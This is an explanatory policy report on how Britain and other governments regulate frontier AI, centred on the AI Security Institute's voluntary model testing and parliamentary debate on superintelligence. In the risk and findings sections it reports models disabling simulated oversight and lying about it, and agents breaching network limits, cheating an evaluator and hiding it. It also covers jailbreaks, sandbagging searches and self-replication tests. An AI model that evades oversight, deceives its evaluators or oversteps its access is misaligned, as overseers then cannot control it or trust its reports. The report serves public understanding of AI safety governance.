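# How governments regulate frontier AI and superintelligence risk: the United Kingdom and its alternatives

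## What frontier AI and superintelligence mean, and what tools governments have

Frontier AI regulation is the body of laws, agreements and informal arrangements through which governments try to limit the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Governments held their first international summit on the subject in November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, and their approaches have since diverged. Some rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily, some require companies to publish safety information, China approves AI services before release, and legislators in London and Washington have proposed banning the most advanced form of the technology. Part of the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, but much of it is about what a law can regulate in practice, which depends on how the law defines its terms.

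### Models, agents and weights

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, unlike a program that only plays chess or ranks search results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier AI only as particularly capable general-purpose AI, so the models covered by the term change as AI improves. A model at the frontier in 2024 is ordinary now. A statute on "frontier" models therefore needs either a numerical threshold or an official who keeps the list of covered models up to date.

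The number is usually *training compute*, the count of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb multiplies the model's parameters (the numerical values it learns in training) by the number of words or word-pieces in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion word-pieces of data therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Legislators like the measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows for sure what a model can do until it exists. The European Union and California both use thresholds based on it. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and it is probably getting rougher. Bengio and colleagues note that recent improvements come increasingly from refining a model after its initial training and from letting it compute for longer when it answers. A training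 count does not include the computing a model does when it answers.

An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using digital tools, with little or no human oversight. Given a report of a software fault, an agent might read the code, write a fix, run the tests and install the new version without a person approving each step. The same model can be used in a chatbot or an agent, but an agent can do more before anyone can intervene, which is why some proposals regulate agents separately from models.

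An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, or weights, the developer has published for anyone to download. Researchers and small companies benefit greatly, because building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But a developer cannot recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a rule that restrains only companies hosting their own models would delay public access to similar abilities by roughly a year.

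### What counts as superintelligence

Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, has no settled definition. The Safety Report's glossary has more than a hundred terms but no entry for superintelligence. It does include artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks).

Most definitions compare the machine with people. In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, Lord Tarassenko recommended the scale that researchers at Google DeepMind devised for general intelligence (Hansard, 2026). Its first level, "emerging", corresponds to an unskilled person. The next three correspond to the median skilled adult, the top 10% and the top 1%. At the fifth level, "superhuman", the system outperforms everybody. The scale also separates narrow from general ability, a distinction that matters a lot in drafting a law. AlphaFold,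 which predicts the shapes of proteins, is already superhuman at that one task, and nobody proposes to ban it. In the same debate, Lord Clement-Jones used a similar test: AI that surpasses human intelligence "across all domains".

Baroness Foster defined superintelligence by what it could do to a country, describing systems capable of outsmarting experts, compromising national security and upending international stability. The British bill to ban superintelligence also takes a security-based approach.

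A system can count as superintelligent under one of these definitions but not another. AI ability is uneven, or "jagged" as researchers call it, so a system may do graduate-level science yet miscount the objects in a picture. A system that could take down a power grid but was hopeless at some everyday task would pass the security test and fail the "all domains" test. The security test also depends on the defender. A model able to overwhelm a small state's networks might get nowhere against a large state's, and the result would change as defences were updated. Comparison with humans is easier to test in a laboratory, but the security test is closer to what people fear. Under either definition, a ban on *developing* superintelligence has to apply before the system exists, so someone has to predict which projects will lead to it.

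By July 2026 AI reasoned at expert level in mathematics and science, and the complexity of the tasks it could handle was doubling every four to seven months, according to Business Standard's account of the first assessment by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) reported that month that the panel expected agents to soon finish work that takes human programmers days or weeks. Lord Clement-Jones told peers in January that superintelligence was the explicit goal of the major companies and that many experts thought it possible within five to ten years. Lord Tarassenko said the views of the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind fell between those of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks it is a long way off, and Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks it is much closer. He also said general AI was still at level one, which is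 hard to square with what the UN panel found six months later, so the January forecasts for superintelligence should be treated with caution too.

### The dangers governments have in mind

The International AI Safety Report, commissioned by the countries at Bletchley Park, is the closest thing governments have to a shared description of the risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed. It recommends no policies. Its advisory panel has nominees from over 30 countries and international bodies. The published list includes China, the EU and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. The second edition came out in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025, so its description of the limits of current systems is dated.

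It is well established that criminals and groups linked to states use AI in real cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that, by its own estimate, an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues are much less sure whether AI has made attacks more frequent, because better detection would produce the same rise in the statistics. Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find vulnerabilities, and Bengio and colleagues leave open which side will gain more in the end.

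The evidence on biological weapons, by contrast, comes mostly from tests of knowledge. One model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. Nobody has measured well how much a lack of knowledge has held attackers back. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and experiments that compare people working with and without AI are difficult to run.

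Experts disagree most about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system that can undermine control, tends to use that ability harmfully, and is deployed somewhere that gives it the chance. Researchers have seen parts of this behaviour in laboratories, where models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that, as of December 2025, AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control.

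Events in the summer of 2026 cast some doubt on that judgement. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the incident by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio, who also co-chairs that panel, said in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that all three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

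People did stop the agents, and the panel gives no probability or date for anything worse. The panel also defines loss of control more loosely than the Safety Report does, as a situation in which humans cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An incident that ends after a few weeks could arguably meet the panel's definition, but it clearly does not meet the Safety Report's. Legislators writing any law triggered by "loss of control" would have to choose between the two definitions.

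All of these risks involve what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave the public exposed. The July 2026 *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI goes a little further, warning that firm proof may arrive too late to use.

### Five tools, sorted by what happens if nobody acts

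Governments have five main tools for dealing with a dangerous technology. The useful way to sort them is by what a developer may legally do under each if officials take no action.

A **voluntary commitment** is a promise that no law enforces, so a developer can break it without legal penalty. In 2006, for example, the Food Standards Agency published salt reduction targets for British food manufacturers, and a company that missed one broke no law. Voluntary commitments are quick to set up and easy to revise, but they last only as long as companies find them worthwhile.

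Under a **disclosure duty**, the developer is also free to go ahead but must publish or report safety information. American factories, for example, have had to report their annual releases of listed toxic chemicals since the late 1980s. The reporting rule gives neighbours, investors and officials information they can act on, but does not itself forbid the releases.

An **emergency power** lets an authority order a developer to stop when a stated danger arises. Until then, the developer may proceed. A British health and safety inspector, for example, can halt work on a building site immediately if they see a risk of serious injury. The power works only if the authority knows about the danger and the activity can be stopped. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but an order to stop an open-weight model would achieve very little once thousands of people have downloaded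 it.

**Licensing** makes an activity unlawful until an authority approves it. For example, a company may not sell a new medicine in Britain until the medicines regulator has examined the evidence on its safety, quality and effectiveness. Licensing is attractive because the company has to produce the evidence, but for frontier AI that evidence may not exist. Bengio said in July 2026 that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). A regulator that demanded such a guarantee would in effect ban the technology. If it accepted test results instead, they might be unreliable, because models now often recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently outside the test.

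A **prohibition** makes an activity unlawful, with no authority able to approve it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath told the Lords that over 98% of the world's nations had ratified it. A prohibition removes the need to judge the safety of each case, but its effect then depends on how the banned activity is defined. The convention defines chemical weapons partly by purpose, so chlorine is lawful for treating water but not for use as a weapon. It's not obvious where the equivalent line would fall for an AI system designed to serve many purposes.

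In practice, regulatory regimes combine these tools. British law requires a licence for research on human embryos and forbids the regulator to license any experiment beyond 14 days of development. Hansard records Lord Hunt citing this as a model for superintelligence, because Mary Warnock's committee proposed the limit in the 1980s, when laboratories could keep embryos alive for only two days. The law is a good precedent for legislating ahead of the science but a weaker one for enforcement, because an embryo's development is easy to measure in days and there is not yet a comparable measure of intelligence.

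### Whose law applies

A government can regulate companies on its own territory and products sold in its own market. Beyond that, it needs the cooperation of other governments. Most frontier developers are in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) or China (DeepSeek and Alibaba). Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which gives Britain more leverage than most countries, though the parent company is American. UN News (2026) describes powerful AI as in the hands of "very few governments and companies".

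Parliament could forbid a company to train a certain kind of model in Britain or offer it to British customers, but in practice it could not stop the company from training the model in Texas. Even voluntary cooperation can depend on a foreign government. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI limited the preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government asked it to. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) reports that in October the US government dropped a request that American companies withhold new models from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests them. That account rests on a Reuters summary of a *Telegraph* story, so the details are uncertain. If it is right, British testers had depended on a US government decision in which Britain had no vote.

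### Terms from the British Parliament

In the British cases, a statement's weight depends heavily on whether it comes from a minister's announcement, a committee's recommendation or a clause in a bill.

- A *written statement* is a formal announcement that a minister makes to Parliament on paper, without a speech or debate.
- A *written answer* is a minister's published reply to a question that a member of either House has put in writing.
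- A *select committee* is a cross-party group of members that takes evidence on a subject and publishes recommendations, which the government may reject.
- A *private member's bill* is a proposed law from a member who is not a minister, and few become law without government support.
- *Secondary legislation* consists of rules that ministers make under powers in an existing Act of Parliament, usually with much less scrutiny than a new Act would get.

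## Voluntary testing by the UK's AI Security Institute

Britain has no law specifically for frontier AI. It relies mainly on the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models with the developers' permission, often before release. The institute has no power to make a company hand over a model or to block a release if it finds something dangerous.

### From Bletchley Park to the Cabinet Office

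Rishi Sunak's government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, building on a taskforce that had spent the previous months hiring AI researchers into government. At the Bletchley Park summit that month, several leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a written statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, calls the institute the first body of its kind in the world. Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

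Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, so the letter doesn't show a retreat from worries about loss of control. The institute still researches how to oversee AI systems that do not behave as intended.

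In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Its budget is large for a government testing body but less than the cost of building one leading model. The UK government then moved the institute from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister, according to its *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The institute's remit is still to research the risks of advanced AI, develop and test ways to reduce them, and tell governments what it finds.

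### How a voluntary test works

No law requires developers to let the institute test their models, so each test depends on an agreement between the institute and a developer. The institute has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and continuing collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company decides which models to offer for testing and how early.

The developer then opens a connection through which the institute's software can send requests to the model and receive its answers. The weights stay with the company. The institute usually tests a *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved at some point in its development. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, testers sometimes get this access before release, and sometimes with different safeguards from those the public will meet. The difference in safeguards matters because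 if a model refuses every dangerous request, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further and supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

Testers next give the model tasks in areas such as cyberattack, chemistry and biology, and the skills an AI system would need to escape human control. Some tasks are question sets that software marks automatically. In others, the model acts as an agent on a simulated computer network, or specialists spend hours trying to break its safeguards. The institute also runs trials that compare people working with and without AI. The institute often cannot retrain the model in the way a determined attacker might, and warns that it may therefore underestimate what models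 can do.

The AI Security Institute gives its test results to the developer, which can fix the weaknesses before launch, and to government departments and security agencies. The institute acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared results mainly within government and with AI companies. The trends report does not name the models or companies behind its scores. The institute has published results for some named models in 2026 but, with good reason, keeps the details of its most dangerous tests secret.

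If the institute and the developer disagree about whether a model is safe enough, the developer decides. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments differ. The institute can warn ministers, but ministers have no dedicated power to halt the release either. The institute is not asking for such a power. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hopes to develop good practice with companies, which could later feed into formal standards. Since most results are private, outsiders can't tell how often a developer has overruled the testers.

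### What the institute has found

Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told the House of Lords that the institute had tested more than 30 models by January 2026. The trends report combines two years of those tests. It covers models released up to October 2025, so its scores are now best read as a record of how fast models were changing.

In biology, the institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions and gave them to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 38%. The best models in 2025 scored about 60% higher in relative terms. The institute also asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This experiment tested whether people could write a protocol, not whether they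 could carry it out. The institute reports that novices with AI have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, but gives no figures for them in the report.

The institute found a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets a model to answer many requests it should refuse, in every system it tested. For one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method for getting help with biological misuse. For another model, released six months later, this took more than seven hours and a new method. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, so more capable models were not reliably harder to break. The report attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into defence. Not all companies make that effort, and protection outside biology was often much weaker.

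The report found no sign of models trying to escape control of their own accord, although some of the necessary skills were improving. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, such as buying computing power and copying a model onto it, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. Models did worse at the later stages, where a copy has to establish itself and keep running. The institute also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming to appear less capable, and found none. However, the search relied on the models' visible reasoning, so it would have missed a model that did not write down its intention.

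The AI Security Institute's finding on cyberattacks is the one ministers quote most. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which the institute published in May 2026, measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems. The institute timed experts on just over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time, with every model held to the same limit on the text it could read and write. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

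On this measure, task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which Narayan rounded to five in the statement to Parliament. The institute's estimate in November 2025 had been eight months. The revision raises the implied annual growth in task length from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold.

The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and data on software tasks from METR, an American non-profit, give a similar figure of 4.2 months. Measurements are less reliable at the top of the scale. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did almost as well, so the test could no longer show how much further the two models' abilities went.

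The institute therefore also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack with many steps. In December 2025 it reported that models still struggled with these. By May a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also completed a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. An earlier checkpoint had done less well, so the results of a pre-release test can be out of date by the time a model is released. But the simulated networks were small and had no active defenders, and the model started with a foothold inside them, so the results do not show that it could break into a well-defended company.

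The AI Security Institute later found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

After AI agents in one of its own cyber tests acted against real people, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most testing around the start of October, according to its account of the pause and resumption in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

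The institute's most recent warning came in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. Burnham read part of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, in an exchange published in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development, though how far it will go is "highly uncertain". It added that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

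### The Seoul commitments

The institute's tests depend on agreements with individual companies. The closest thing to a shared set of promises is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed and four joined later. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, and Zhipu from China. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

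Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them, and to define thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. It also promised to publish a safety framework explaining these measures by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The promise to stop is strong on paper, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. The text also gives AISI no right to test anything. Companies agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and the references to government evaluation mean a company's home government, which for most signatories is not Britain's.

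The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. Several signatories missed the Paris deadline, but at least twelve of the twenty had published one by the end of 2025. That is probably more than would have done so without the commitments, but publishing a framework doesn't prove that a company follows it when a launch is at stake.

The best-known dispute concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available in March 2025. The company published a short safety document about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks by AISI and other outside testers. It had earlier described the March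 version as experimental.

The parliamentarians had the stronger argument about the spirit of the commitments. A safety report is most useful before the public starts using a model, and the public was already using this one, whatever Google called it. Google's reply about testing did not address the delay in publication. Google did have a reasonable defence under the letter of the commitments, which require transparency but set no deadline for reporting on each model. No court or regulator could settle the matter, so the only consequence was publicity.

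### Why the government prefers voluntary access

Baroness Lloyd told peers that close collaboration with the companies was "the best way to proceed". A good part of the case for this is that voluntary testing can change quickly. The institute's cyber tests went from useful to nearly saturated within months, so a law prescribing them would have needed amending almost at once. That is a reason not to write particular tests into law, but Parliament could still create a right of access in a single clause and let the institute choose the tests.

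Trust is harder to legislate for than access to models. A company that volunteers its internal tools and explains its safeguards gives testers far more than access alone, and it may become more guarded if the findings could block a launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, and developers have an interest in hearing about those flaws. But banks give sensitive information to supervisors who can fine them, so compulsion doesn't rule out candour. It's unclear how AI companies would respond to compulsion, which Britain has never tried, and much would depend on whether the same people tested models and punished companies.

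Keeping testing voluntary may also help the institute recruit. It pays less than the private sector but has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and many researchers would presumably rather investigate models than enforce rules. The Commons committee says that voluntary cooperation and access to talent have made the institute's work possible. A separate body could enforce rules while the researchers stayed at the institute, though the two might then compete for the same scarce staff.

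Another argument for voluntary testing is that cooperation has many times given the institute models that Parliament could not have compelled a foreign company to hand over. This would be the most persuasive argument if the cooperation were dependable, but in September 2026 it proved unreliable.

### What goodwill cannot secure

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld another model, Mythos 5.1, offering it only to a set of American organisations. An American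 official explained that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing new models with partners.

The White House reversed the request in October. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the interruption lasted 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. Diplomacy restored access faster than any court case would have, which is a fair point in favour of the voluntary system. But 17 days is a long time when companies release several major models in a month, and Britain had no legal grounds to object.

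A statutory right of access would give Britain more leverage but would not make it independent of Washington. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, which would give a company planning a British launch a reason to press its own government for permission. This would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale in Britain. A company facing a British legal duty and a conflicting White House request might also delay its British launch.

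The institute can test an open-weight model without permission once it is released, but by then everyone else can download it too. Voluntary access before release therefore matters most for these models. Chinese companies publish many of the best ones, and they have the least reason to cooperate with a British agency.

The institute's lack of any power to act on its findings is probably a more serious weakness than its lack of a right of access. The government's answer is that testing already changes what companies do, and its *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says the institute helps them fix vulnerabilities before their systems come into wide use. That is believable for flaws that are easy to fix, since a company gains from fixing them. It is much weaker evidence that a developer would respond to a finding by postponing a flagship model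 for months while its rivals went ahead. A voluntary system has the least influence in that case, and the published evidence doesn't show what any developer would do.

Parliament is not well placed to find out whether developers act on the institute's test results. The Business and Trade Committee complained to the institute's director that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Publishing more of the results, including whether developers acted on them, would not require new powers over companies, although some companies might share less if they expected the information to be made public.

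## What UK ministers have told Parliament about superintelligence

Labour won the July 2024 election promising to bring the most powerful AI models under binding law. Ministers have since told Parliament repeatedly that they take superintelligence seriously, that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, and that they cannot discuss future legislation. By the autumn of 2026 they sounded much more worried but had still not introduced the promised law.

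### The promise of 2024

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Computer Weekly quoted it at the time. The pledge did not cover the thousands of businesses that only use AI.

A softer version appeared in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024. Ministers write this speech, and the monarch reads it at the opening of a session of Parliament to announce the laws the government wants to pass. The government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models. In the published text of *The King's Speech 2024*, the promises on employment rights and English devolution each have the name of a bill beside them in brackets, but the AI promise does not. Coulter reported for Reuters, in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*, that ministers had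 stopped short of proposing any specific law.

The briefing notes gave no detail either, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The best clue was an earlier proposal by Peter Kyle, the new science secretary, for a statutory code that would make companies share their safety test results.

### How the bill slipped

Ministers first planned a short bill on large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT. It would have required companies to give their models to the AI Security Institute for testing. If Parliament had passed the bill, the institute would have had a legal right of access well before the White House interrupted its work in September 2026.

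The AI bill was already late by March 2025. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) links the delay to the new administration in Washington. US Vice-President JD Vance had recently told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could inhibit innovation, and Britain had declined to sign the summit's declaration.

In June 2025 Kyle dropped the short bill in favour of a "comprehensive" one covering both safety and copyright, planned for the next session of Parliament. TechMarketView's *UK government delays AI regulation* (2025) put the delay at a year or more. Combining the two subjects probably made the safety rules harder to pass, because artists and AI companies were already fighting over copyright. A testing duty for a handful of developers did not depend on the outcome of that dispute.

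Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic", according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. A year into the government's term, ministers had not published even a consultation. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a Labour supporter of a ban blamed "competing priorities". Given the timing of the first delay, the government's wish to stay close to Washington was probably at least as important.

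### The standard answer

On 10 December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second Commons chamber where MPs debate without voting. He described superintelligence as a possible cause of human extinction and asked for an AI bill. The transcript is on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records.

MPs disagreed about what the government's policy was. Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, had given evidence to the Commons science committee the week before. Its chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, said Kendall had promised to legislate where there was a need but had not committed to an AI bill. Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, said Kendall had suggested there would be no general AI law in this Parliament.

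Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, replied for the government that "the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use", because that is where the risk arises and where action is most practical. He listed laws that already apply, including data protection, equality and competition law and the Online Safety Act. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and equality lawyer, said she knew of no British cases on the kind of algorithmic bias she had described, and Narayan offered to look at any gap she found. He said the government did not speculate about new legislation.

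Narayan did not mention superintelligence or loss of control, although Mohamed had spent much of his opening speech on them. Equality law may help a job applicant rejected by a biased program, but it has very little to do with whether a company may build a system that nobody can control.

Ministers were more direct in writing. On 3 December, Narayan wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Narayan added that the AI Security Institute would build the evidence and that the government would take further steps "where required". Two weeks later, Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister in the Lords, was asked what assessment the government had made of the risks. She repeated Narayan's paragraphs almost word for word but left out the sentence about further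 steps (Parallel Parliament). She explained who was gathering evidence but gave no assessment.

On 26 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked how the government planned to regulate the development of superintelligence. Baroness Lloyd answered that people still debate what the term means and whether anyone can achieve it (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). She said the institute would watch for "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, pointed out that 18 months had passed since the election without a consultation or a draft bill. Lloyd said she would keep peers informed "should and when" the government brought forward a consultation. This was a weaker commitment than the manifesto's because it made even the consultation conditional.

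### Baroness Lloyd's reply of 29 January 2026

Three days later Lord Hunt asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. Baroness Lloyd's reply, recorded in Hansard, was the most detailed answer a minister gave Parliament on the subject that winter.

She began by saying that existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use, because they best understand the risks in their own sectors. She gave three examples, none of which limits what kind of model a company may build: data protection guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, an AI strategy from the communications regulator Ofcom, and a Financial Conduct Authority review of how AI could change financial services.

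She then said that the AI Security Institute tracks abilities that would help AI evade human control, shares its evidence with the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre, and supports a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human values. This part of the reply came closest to Lord Hunt's concern and shows that the government treats loss of control as a real subject for research.

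On new law, she said the government was "prepared to step up" but that she could not speculate on legislation "ahead of parliamentary announcements".

Lloyd did answer whether Britain works with other countries on AI risk, citing an international AI testing network that the institute co-ordinates, the United Nations scientific panel, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. These can improve measurement or set shared standards, but none would pause development.

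The minister did not answer the question about a moratorium, and did not use the words "moratorium" or "superintelligence". She did not say whether Britain would support a pause if another country proposed one, or what would have to happen first. Lord Tarassenko had asked when the government would consult on regulating general-purpose AI, and whether the consultation would consider making companies open their models to testing. She gave him no date and did not say whether it would consider testing. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara had sought the opposite assurance to the one Lord Hunt wanted, that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence. She did not give him that assurance either.

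By convention, ministers do not reveal the contents of a King's Speech in advance, so Lloyd could hardly have promised a bill. The convention doesn't explain her silence on a moratorium or a consultation, because the government can propose a moratorium to other governments, or open a consultation, without an Act of Parliament.

She came closest to a substantive reply in her closing argument, when she said that Britain's safety depends on being competitive in a world with AI because "it matters who influences and builds the models". In *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, Hersey (2026) took this to be the government's way of dismissing the proposal. Her argument also matched what Kendall, the technology secretary, had told an audience at Bloomberg the day before: "We are in a race for the future" (*Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg*, 2026).

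Lord Hunt complained that companies were racing, each feeling compelled to go faster because the others did. Telling him that Britain should race well does not address that complaint, although a country with its own AI industry probably does have more say over international standards.

Lord Leong, a government whip, answered another question on superintelligence on 3 February. He said some experts expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), and added, "We will legislate where necessary". He also said the AI Security Institute tested models against "clear red lines", including self-replication and deception. The phrase is misleading because crossing a red line usually has consequences, and the institute cannot stop a model that crosses one. When Viscount Colville asked whether Britain might copy a Californian duty on developers to publish an assessment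 of catastrophic risks, Leong talked about investment and AI skills training instead.

### The 2026 King's Speech and a new prime minister

The King opened the next session of Parliament on 13 May 2026 with a programme of 37 bills. The comprehensive AI bill that Kyle had intended to introduce in that session was not among them. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) found no plans for further AI regulation or for settling the copyright dispute. A Regulating for Growth Bill would instead let businesses test new AI products under temporarily relaxed rules. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* contrasts the omission of an AI bill with the government's repeated commitments to legislate. A week after the session opened, Narayan told MPs that the government relied on "robust regulation at the point of use", the AI Security Institute and a growing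 industry of private firms that check AI products, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had held AI policy. He also made Narayan the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*). Narayan now works in both the Cabinet Office, which also houses the AI Security Institute, and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Commons science committee wrote to him at both departments on 4 September and asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The reorganisation brought AI policy closer to the prime minister but did not change what companies must do by law.

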